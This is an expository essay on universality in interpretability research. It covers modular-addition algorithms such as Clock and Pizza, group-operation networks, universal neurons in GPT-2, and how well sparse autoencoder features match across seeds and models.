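The filter $k_c$ combines neighbouring positions within one channel $c$, and the weights $m_{jc}$ then mix the channels. If the same few filters $k_c$ recur at every depth, that is evidence against the view that only early layers have anything in common. But the features depend just as much on $m_{jc}$. One network could apply a blurring filter to a channel for fur, and another could apply the same filter to a channel for wheels. Networks that combine neighbouring positions in similar ways could therefore still have completely different features.

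### How far early recurrence should move anyone

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. According to broad universality, most features recur across networks in general. According to the narrow hypothesis, features recur only where the data and architecture force them to. Both predict that simple detectors will recur in early vision. Say that broad universality gives this a probability of 0.95 and the narrow hypothesis gives it 0.90. Someone who starts out 30% confident in broad universality should then move to

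$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.285}{0.915} \approx 31\%$$

Early recurrence is almost certain on this view, yet it changes the person's mind by only about one percentage point, because it was to be expected either way. The result depends heavily on the second probability:

| Chance of early recurrence if the narrow hypothesis is true | Confidence in broad universality afterwards |
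|---|---|
| 0.90 | 31% |
| 0.50 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 98% |

For Gabor filters, 0.90 seems about right, because sparse coding had produced oriented filters from photographs long before anyone compared InceptionV1 with AlexNet. High-low frequency detectors surprised the people who found them, so a lower figure such as 0.50 is easier to defend. But people can be surprised that a detector exists without being surprised that it recurs. Once researchers knew that one network had these detectors, and that many photographs show sharp objects against blurred backgrounds, they had good reason to expect them in the next network too.

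More networks don't help much either. If ten networks each gave independent evidence with the same two probabilities, confidence would rise from 30% to 42%. It would rise less if the networks were closely related.

A better test would measure something that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Researchers could take networks with different architectures, trained on different collections of photographs, and compare SAE features in their middle layers, with untrained networks as a baseline. Suppose the chance that most of those features match is 70% if broad universality is true and 20% if the narrow hypothesis is true. Starting from 30% confidence in broad universality, finding the match would raise it to 60%, and failing to find it would lower it to 14%. Shared quirks such as the curve detectors' combing would also be informative, unless they are by-products of how any network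 builds a curve detector.

Researchers could also change the suspected cause directly, for example by training networks on artificial images that contain texture but no edges. If these networks learned no edge detectors, that would show the detectors depend on the data. It would do less to decide between the hypotheses, because broad universality is compatible with networks needing edges in their data to learn edge detectors.

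These tests work only if people say beforehand what counts as being forced. Otherwise, if dog-head detectors recur in deep layers, a defender of the narrow hypothesis can answer that ImageNet's many dogs forced them, and might be right. In that case, someone who studies ImageNet classifiers could still reuse the finding, but it would give them no reason to expect the same agreement in networks trained on other data.

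## Small networks whose algorithms can be read in full

Researchers can often work out in advance how a network could do arithmetic, which isn't feasible for a network that labels photographs. In modular addition, or clock-face arithmetic, with 59 numbers, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs to add, so researchers can test a network on every possible input. Training takes little compute, so they can repeat it with hundreds of seeds. They can also write solutions as formulas. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes three networks built by hand from square waves and cosine waves, and proves that each adds perfectly as its hidden layer grows without limit. Researchers can compare two trained networks by checking which formula fits each, without judging pictures by eye.

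Small networks whose algorithms can be read in full provide a stricter test of universality than early vision does. The test also favours universality in one respect, because every network learns exactly the same task. If the strong form of universality fails even here, it can't be true in general.

### Adding on a circle

On a clock face, each number is 30 degrees further round than the last. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is the position of 1. A network can do the same by storing each number $a$ as a point on a circle:

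$$E_a = (\cos wa,\; \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the modulus and $k$, the frequency, is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. School trigonometry then gives the point for the sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

With $n = 12$ and $k = 1$, the points for 10 and 3 are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The formulas combine them into (0.87, 0.5), which is the point for 1. The network then scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

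With only one frequency, a small error could change the network's answer, because the right answer, 1, scores 1.00 and the wrong answer 2 scores 0.87. With $k = 5$, neighbouring numbers are 150 degrees apart on the circle, so 1 and 2 get very different scores. If the network adds the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1. Trained networks usually combine several frequencies in this way.

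### Clock and Pizza

Neel Nanda and colleagues had found this procedure in a small transformer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named it Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and asked whether networks always learn it. Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. So they trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed attention, which meant it could only add the two embeddings before its ReLU layer. Both learned the task.

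The network with fixed attention used a different procedure, which they called Pizza. It starts from the midpoint of the two points:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line it is on. That takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can supply those, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The scores are approximately

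$$\text{Clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor makes Pizza less sure of some sums than others, as the scores for the right answer on a clock face show:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the inputs are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the lines meet. A Pizza network can still find the answer by using more circles, on which the same numbers are no longer opposite. The network with fixed attention was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three. The network with ordinary attention needed three circles to be right every time.

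Zhong and colleagues used measurements to tell the two algorithms apart, rather than relying on how the circles looked. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the first network's outputs, and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how the output responds to a small change in each embedding. A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings must respond equally to both. The similarity between the two responses was 99.37% with fixed attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention. When they blended the two kinds of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

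So networks with the same training data and the same perfect accuracy appeared to use different algorithms. But Zhong and colleagues compared only networks whose embeddings form clear circles. Of the transformers that learned the task perfectly, 34.31% of those with one layer passed the test for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and the researchers left those for later work. The test was strict (a component that mixes two frequencies equally scores 0.5, and a network needed an average of 0.995), so some of the excluded networks may also use the familiar waves. Still, even on a task this simple, the two named algorithms account for a minority of the successful networks.

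### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the usual setup for this task. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that results from doing both. It trains on 40% of the 14,400 ordered pairs and is tested on the other 8,640. The test pairs combine familiar rearrangements in new ways, so a network can get them right only if it has learned the rule.

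Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ so that multiplying matrices gives the same result as combining elements. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

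where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is largest when $c = ab$. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, the score becomes $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, and each frequency is a different representation. Clock is therefore a special case.

The theory also lists every basic representation a network could use. $S_5$ has six, apart from a trivial one. Any of them can solve the task alone except the sign representation, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. A working combination needs at least one of the other five, so there are 62 possible combinations, all known before training.

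Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each, 56 networks in all. They also trained one of the architectures on $S_5$ with 50 seeds. They concluded that every network used their algorithm. In the $S_5$ network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs, and removing the rest did not hurt performance.

The choice of representations varied between seeds. Most of the 50 networks used two, typically the sign representation and a four-dimensional one called standard, but some used more. Three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The researchers had expected networks to prefer simpler representations, but simplicity explained the pattern only loosely. Networks commonly learned five-dimensional representations when four dimensions would have been enough. They also preferred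 standard to another four-dimensional representation that performs better for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues therefore accepted the weak form of universality and rejected the strong one.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) repeated the setup with 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the rearrangements of six objects, and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found neurons that sort rearrangements into cosets, equal-sized classes such as "even" and "odd". In the simplest case, a neuron receives +1 if the left rearrangement is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the right one, so the contributions cancel when the rearrangements are both even or both odd. A second neuron receives the negative of the total. The two neurons form the same circuit as the earlier tiny network B, with "odd"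 in place of "on".

Other neurons test whether a given object ends up in a given position. For example, object 1 ends up in position 5 if the first rearrangement moves it to some middle position and the second moves whatever is there to position 5. Each middle position has a different number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). The neuron starts with the number for the position where the first rearrangement puts object 1, and subtracts the number for the position whose object the second moves to position 5. The result is zero exactly when the two positions are the same. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of object and position, identify any rearrangement of five objects.

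The evidence that the networks use cosets is fairly strong. By the researchers' measure, over 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most hardly varied within them. When the researchers removed the neurons that failed this test, 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks kept exactly the same accuracy. Reversing the sign of one side's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the cancelling account predicts.

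Stander and colleagues could not find the tables of matrices or the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They also proved that counting shared cosets can produce outputs that correlate with the matrix formula, so most of the original evidence fits either account.

One of their arguments seems weaker. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$, which they say the matrix account does not predict. But ReLU is half the absolute value plus half of $x$, and here $x$ is the sum of one number from the left input and one from the right. The $x$ part therefore carries no information about how the inputs combine, so dropping it should do little harm under either account. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics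 of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly reports that networks for modular addition keep perfect accuracy after ReLU is replaced with any of a broad class of other functions.

Both teams may have been partly right. According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), each described individual neurons correctly but lacked a precise account of how they combine. The paper offers a third account and checks it on 100 $S_5$ networks, but this account doesn't fit all of them either. Researchers can evidently know the possible solutions in advance and still disagree about which one a network has learned.

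### One algorithm and one geometry

In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that the circuits for modular addition differ much less than they seem to. They based their account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder defines a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

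A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so this account replaces exact cosets with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers close together on a network's circle. The neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52 on the circle with frequency 17, and 20 and 39 on the circle with frequency 3. A neuron on the first circle can indicate that the answer is probably 52, 0 or 7, and a neuron on the second that it is probably 39, 0 or 20. Only 0 is in both sets. On this account, Clock and Pizza are two ways of narrowing down the answer.

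The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random, then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every other by more than a share $\delta$ of the maximum score, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, five frequencies are enough when $n = 59$, and nine when $n = 5{,}900$. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves, the networks stayed accurate across many training settings. In transformers with several layers, the later neurons needed a more complicated kind of wave.

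Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception that matters for universality, because they use all the available frequencies (29 for $n = 59$) instead of a handful. Adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number, and the researchers do not know why. They also conjecture that approximate cosets explain networks trained on other groups, citing Stander and colleagues in support, but they did not test groups between the extremes of modular addition and full rearrangement.

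*On the geometry and topology of representations*, from December 2025, goes further and disputes that Clock occurs in ordinary training at all. All five researchers behind the May paper also worked on this one, so it is not independent confirmation. They treated all the neurons with one frequency as a group and started from the wave each neuron computes before ReLU. With $\theta_a = wa$ and a phase $\varphi$ that is the same for both inputs, a neuron's value is

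$$\cos(\theta_a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b+\varphi) = (\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\varphi - (\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\varphi$$

Every such neuron depends on the inputs only through the two brackets, which are the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$, so the group's activations form a flat disc, as in Pizza. If the phases for the two inputs are independent, the activations instead form a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions.

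The researchers downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that it also contained a disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. They then recorded the pair of inputs that excited each neuron most across hundreds of networks. With either kind of attention, these pairs mostly had $a$ close to $b$. They also used a method that counts holes in a cloud of points (a disc has none, a circle has one loop and a torus has two loops around a hollow). Across 100 seeds for each design, the first layer was mostly a disc with both kinds of attention. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them or using attention, formed a torus.

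This is good evidence that the first layers of the supposed Clock and Pizza networks have much the same shape, but not that the networks are identical. The sensitivity measure of Zhong and colleagues still separates the two types on average, though individual networks overlap. The average gap is 0.775, compared with about 0.03 on the same scale for the neurons' preferred inputs. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term that depends directly on the sum, as Clock requires. The researchers can group the torus network with the others only by counting a disc as a flattened torus, which is a looser standard than having the same shape.

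### The verdict at each level

These studies disagree less about the measurements than about which differences matter:

| What one compares | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| answers | yes, all are correct |
| general strategy for modular addition | yes, on the account of McCracken and colleagues |
| shape of the first layer | nearly, for the two kinds of attention, but not for the torus network |
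| sensitivity to each input | partly, with different averages and some overlap |
| particular frequencies or representations | often not, even between seeds |

Even a number that looks objective can depend on how a network is described. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) measures how many independent ways a network's outputs can change when its weights change. For a network that adds modulo 7, the researchers counted 294 ways in total, but only 6 that fit a shared pattern chosen beforehand. Untrained networks gave the same two figures, so neither reflects anything the network learned.

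The more abstract the level at which networks agree, the less we can infer about their parts. If a new network is known to add modulo 59 with five frequencies, there are 118,755 ways to choose those five from the 29 available, and the shared algorithm doesn't determine which set the network uses. Disabling frequency 17 could therefore ruin one network and do nothing to another. The abstract description is still useful, because a researcher who knows to look for waves can find them quickly with a standard Fourier analysis.

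Some disagreements between seeds are less serious than others. For a prime modulus, multiplying every number by 2 keeps all the sums correct but turns each frequency into a different one. The task therefore gives no reason to prefer any frequency, so we should not expect every seed to pick the same ones. No relabelling of the rearrangements in $S_5$ turns one representation into another, so the variation that Chughtai and colleagues found there is better evidence against the strong form. Part of that variation may still come from how they described the networks. Stander and colleagues found that neurons for one subgroup matched different representations in different runs, although the circuits behaved identically.

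### What carries over to large models

Small networks can provide a clear counterexample to the claim that similarly trained networks always share their features, and one is enough to refute it. They are much worse evidence of how often large models share features. In modular addition, many solutions are exactly equally good, so which one a network learns depends on chance. In photographs or text, some features are common and useful while others are rare, which might lead different networks to learn the same ones. Spare capacity could also make networks more likely to share features. The networks that use all 29 frequencies necessarily use the same ones, and a large model might similarly have room for every useful alternative.

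Success on toy tasks is no easier to extend to large models. Each of these small networks learns one rule with no exceptions, and often keeps training long after memorizing its examples, until it gets every new case right. A language model learns a great many tasks at once from messy data, and nobody can list all its possible inputs or write down the formulas it might have learned. Chughtai and colleagues did not test larger models on practical tasks. Stander and colleagues had every input, a small network and a well-developed mathematical theory, and still found the work difficult and the circuits surprising. Researchers studying large models have none of these advantages, so two teams could easily reach different accounts of the same model and would have less chance of finding out which is right.

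## Evidence from language models

Researchers can train two language models and compare their parts directly, even though nobody can yet write out the full algorithm of a large one. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and predicts the next token. Most of these models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Attention heads in each layer bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons then process each token separately. How similar two models appear depends heavily on whether researchers compare neurons, SAE features, circuits or whole representations.

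### Neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, gave universality a favourable test. They compared five versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design that is tiny by current standards. The five had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their seed, so neurons that failed to match here would be unlikely to match across bigger differences. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through all five models and correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. They scored neuron $i$ by its excess correlation:

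$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_{j}\,\rho^{m}_{ij} \;-\; \max_{j}\,\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $m$ runs over the other four models, and $\rho^{m}_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$. $\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and the $j$-th random mixture of that model's neurons. Subtracting the second term removes agreement that does not depend on single neurons.

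They counted a neuron as universal if its score was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small and about 1.3% in EleutherAI's Pythia-160M. Dravid and colleagues found that the shared fraction falls as vision models grow, and the two sizes of GPT-2 fit that pattern. But Pythia-160M has about as many neurons as GPT-2 small and less than a third of its share of universal neurons, so size can't be the whole explanation.

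Universal neurons matched consistently across the other four models. On average, a neuron's best correlation differed by only about 0.1 between the most and least similar model. Neurons also tended to have their closest counterparts at a similar depth.

Most universal neurons have a clear meaning. Some respond to a particular letter, to the token after a comma, to medical text, or to a token's position in the passage. Others are easier to understand from their effect on the output. One makes the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A few change how spread out the model's predictions are without favouring any particular token. Another group makes an attention head attend to the first token of the passage, which in effect switches the head off.

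The threshold of 0.5 above baseline is strict for neurons that mix features. Suppose the random mixtures give a baseline of 0.2. If a neuron detects one feature and its best counterpart mixes that feature equally with another, their correlation is at most 0.71, which is 0.51 above baseline, so the pair can just pass. If the counterpart mixes three features equally, the correlation is at most 0.58, and the pair fails. The other 98.7% of neurons in GPT-2 medium could therefore contain many shared features. Those neurons' activations mostly follow a bell curve, as expected of mixtures, whereas universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally fire strongly.

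*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through training, again in five models. They appeared early and became steadily more common, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the models' prediction errors. This suggests they matter, but they also tend to have large weights, so the fairest comparison would be with removing other neurons whose weights are equally large.

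If curve detectors were typical, we would expect far more than 1% to 5% of neurons to recur. Based on early vision, we would also expect the first layers to agree most, but in GPT-2 the growth in universal neurons was strongest in the deeper layers. As early vision suggests, neurons that recur do tend to be easy to interpret, which makes the earlier worry about studying only clean neurons more serious.

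### SAE features in different models

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features should match across models better than neurons do if different models mix the same features differently. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) pairs features whose activations correlate across two models, then tests whether the directions the SAEs learned for those features are arranged similarly in both. The paper reports similar feature spaces across diverse models, though the degree of similarity varies by topic (emotions, for example). A follow-up, *Semantic Convergence* (2025), found that the similarity persists when one model is four times as large as the other.

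These results compare the arrangement of features that have already been paired, so they don't show what share of all features can be paired. Two models could arrange a thousand common features in the same way and share none of their other thirty thousand. Statistically significant similarity can also be fairly weak, because with enough pairs even a slight resemblance is very unlikely to arise by chance. Wang and colleagues have also identified corresponding SAE features in language models with different architectures.

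*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) counts matching features in two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and a Llama-based model from Nvidia. Embedding models turn a whole text into one list of numbers instead of predicting the next token. Each SAE had about 131,000 features. About 11,000 (8%) had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The search kept only promising candidates, so the true counts could be higher.

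The matched features include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs, half-angle formulas in trigonometry, and the plant genus that contains milkvetch. Early vision gives no reason to expect two companies' models to share a milkvetch feature, and anyone who thought that only simple features near the input recur would have expected them not to. But whether 8% is a lot depends on how well two SAEs trained on the same model agree.

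### Different features from the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired features one to one across the two SAEs to maximize average similarity.

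Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back. Paulo and Belrose measured the similarity of two directions $u$ and $v$ by their cosine:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner feature, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met these criteria. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% were shared.

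Even across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature can therefore be easy to describe and still not appear in a second SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

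This limits comparisons between models. If someone trained a separate SAE of this kind on an exact copy of Pythia-160M, the two SAEs would share only about 42% of their features. A 30% match between two different models would then be 71% of the highest match one could expect. A reader who didn't know the 42% figure might take 30% as evidence that the models mostly differ.

The same problem affects the 8% match between the two embedding models. Peng and colleagues trained a second seed only for smaller SAEs, so there is no ceiling to compare the 8% with. The ceiling would also have to use the same measure as the 8%, because comparing two models by correlated activity is different from comparing directions within one model.

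### Why match rates range from 1% to 92%

Later measurements of agreement between seeds vary widely. Each study below compared SAEs trained on a single model and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to count a match.

| Study | Features per SAE | Matching rule | Training data | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borobia and colleagues, three small models | about 9,000–18,000 | each is the other's nearest neighbour | 1.5 million tokens, reused many times | 1.1–3.9% |
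| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | one to one, encoder and decoder | 8 billion tokens | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | nearest neighbour | 1 billion tokens | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | one to one | about 2 billion samples | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | one to one | about 2 billion samples | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | one to one | about 2 billion samples | 54.5% |

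The lowest figures come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), which examines how deleting some of a model's weights affects its features. The 75% is an average over 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026).

In the embedding model, the share of SAE features also found with another seed falls from 91.8% to 54.5% as the SAE gets wider, but the number of these matched features rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which the model has a definite set of basic features and SAEs find the most common ones first. As the theory predicts, about 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement with wider SAEs, but took this as evidence that SAEs diverge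 with scale. The counts favour a mixed view, since wider SAEs find more matched features but add unmatched ones even faster.

Width cannot explain the figures below 4%, because those SAEs were narrower than the ones that matched at 42% and 54.5%. Borobia and colleagues suggest that a large set of features can describe the same activations in many equivalent ways. But the GPT-2 SAEs were about as large, also had 64 active features per token, and matched far better.

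The matching rule probably explains little of the gap either. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their lenient rule with one-to-one pairing, they matched almost exactly the same features. Requiring two features to be each other's nearest neighbours is stricter than requiring only one to be the other's, but it seems unlikely to reduce 75% to 3%. The threshold cannot explain any of the gap, because it was 0.7 in every case, though choosing 0.5 or 0.9 would change all the figures.

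Training data is the most plausible cause. The pruning study used 1.5 million tokens, over 600 times fewer than the GPT-2 study, and went through them dozens of times. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement improves with more training, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Nobody has varied only the amount of data over this whole range, so differences in the models and training settings may also contribute.

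How often features recur across seeds also depends on the type of SAE. The SAEs in the table keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Features recur much more often in SAEs that use the older method, a penalty on active features. In GPT-2, 81% of the older type's features recurred in at least 95% of runs, compared with 52% for the newer type, but the older type explained less of the variance in the activations (83% instead of 89%). Earlier reports that more than 90% of features match in GPT-2 used the older type with fewer features.

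The text used for training also affects which features an SAE finds. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched. Far fewer principal components matched, at most 15% and usually about 1%.

### SAEs that start from the same weights

Two SAEs can also match misleadingly well if they start with the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching features between layers depended on the shared seed.

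The pruning study may have the same problem. Borobia and colleagues matched 50% to 80% of features between an original model and a lightly pruned copy, about twenty times as many as between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. They take this as evidence that their measurements reflect pruning and not the randomness of SAE training. But the SAEs for the original and pruned models both used seed 0. If training moved many features only slightly from their starting directions, the shared seed alone would make those features match.

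One of the study's main findings, that rare features survived pruning much better than frequent ones, fits this explanation. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Google's Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. An SAE feature that rarely fires gets little training, so it stays near its starting direction. Among SAEs trained from different seeds, which don't share starting directions, features that recur tend to fire more often than features that don't. Borobia and colleagues think pruning spares specialized information. They may be right, but checking this would require repeating the comparison with different seeds.

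### Shared subspaces and rotations

A feature in one SAE may have no match in a second SAE even if the second has missed nothing. Suppose one SAE represents a plane with three feature directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no pair meets a matching threshold of 0.7. But either set can describe every point in the plane with at most two active features.

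Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 10% of features were unstable. These features rarely recurred across seeds, but they covered much the same space. The main directions of that space in one SAE described a second SAE's unstable features nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

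Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though they caution that it may not explain all the unstable features in real models. In GPT-2, the unstable features also covered a large space, with an effective dimension around 60% of the layer's. Any two spaces that large must overlap considerably, so reproducing the space across seeds is a much weaker result than reproducing a plane.

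The unstable features contributed less to the model's predictions. Removing them did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. Unstable features often responded to fragments of words, capitals or punctuation, whereas stable features more often represented phrases and broader meanings. The pattern in these SAEs is almost the reverse of the usual picture from early vision, in which simple features recur and complex ones vary. But the researchers compared SAEs trained with different seeds on one model, so the pattern might not hold between models.

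The researchers repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2, a kind of control that the pictures of curve detectors lacked. Few of the untrained model's features were stable, although automatic methods could still generate convincing descriptions of them.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, makes a stronger claim about separately trained models, namely that their residual streams are largely the same except for a rotation. He studied a tiny transformer trained on brackets and nine seeds of Pythia-70m. An SAE trained on one Pythia seed usually failed on another, often doing worse than a constant guess. He then lined up the activations by finding the rotation $R$ that minimizes

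$$\lVert A_2 R - A_1 \rVert_F$$

where each row of $A_1$ and $A_2$ holds the two models' activations for the same token. After this rotation, the first model's SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the second model's activations.

The rotations looked random, which is not very surprising. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through adjustable weights, so little in training would give any one coordinate of the stream a particular meaning. Ordinary neuron activations can't be rotated as freely, so some neurons can recur across seeds even if the residual stream's coordinates don't.

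The evidence that little else differs is weaker. In the bracket model, the SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction therefore requires a matching average and covariance, but not matching features. A better test is whether individual SAE features fire on the same tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation between the features' activations rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, so much of the disagreement remained.

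Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any correction, when decoder directions from separately trained SAEs for two Pythia seeds were matched to their closest counterparts, the cosines averaged over 0.9 at the middle layers. If the coordinates differed by a random rotation, corresponding features should have cosines near zero. SAEs with the same starting weights could produce such matches, but whatever the cause, the cosines can't safely count as evidence of shared features. McCann is an independent researcher whose largest models have about 70 million parameters. His result is a useful hypothesis that others should test on bigger models.

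### Circuits that recur with different parts

The best-known recurring circuit in language models involves induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token. First, an attention head in an earlier layer records, at each token, which token came before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose recorded predecessor is "Ada" and copies that token.

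The components that Gurnee and colleagues list as recurring across language models include induction heads, which copy repeated text, and successor heads, which move from one item in a sequence to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday. Repetition is so common in text that almost any language model benefits from copying. Detecting edges likewise helps with almost any visual task, so early vision gives some reason to expect useful components like these to recur. But no one could have predicted from early vision that language models would have heads that copy repeated text.

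The previous-token heads that Trott studied, which carry out the first step of induction, did not reliably form in the same layer. A researcher can therefore know that a model has such a head without knowing where it is.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) follows several circuits through training and across models of different sizes. One of them completes sentences such as "When Ann and Raj left the shop, Raj gave the bag to". It predicts "Ann", roughly by detecting which name appears twice and choosing the other. The overall algorithm stayed the same even when the attention heads implementing it changed. Larger models used more components and usually changed them less, but some circuits changed substantially even late in training.

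The paper concludes that circuits found in small, fully trained models can be informative about larger ones. That seems right for the algorithm, but it would be a mistake to expect the same attention heads to do the same work in another model, or even in the same model after more training.

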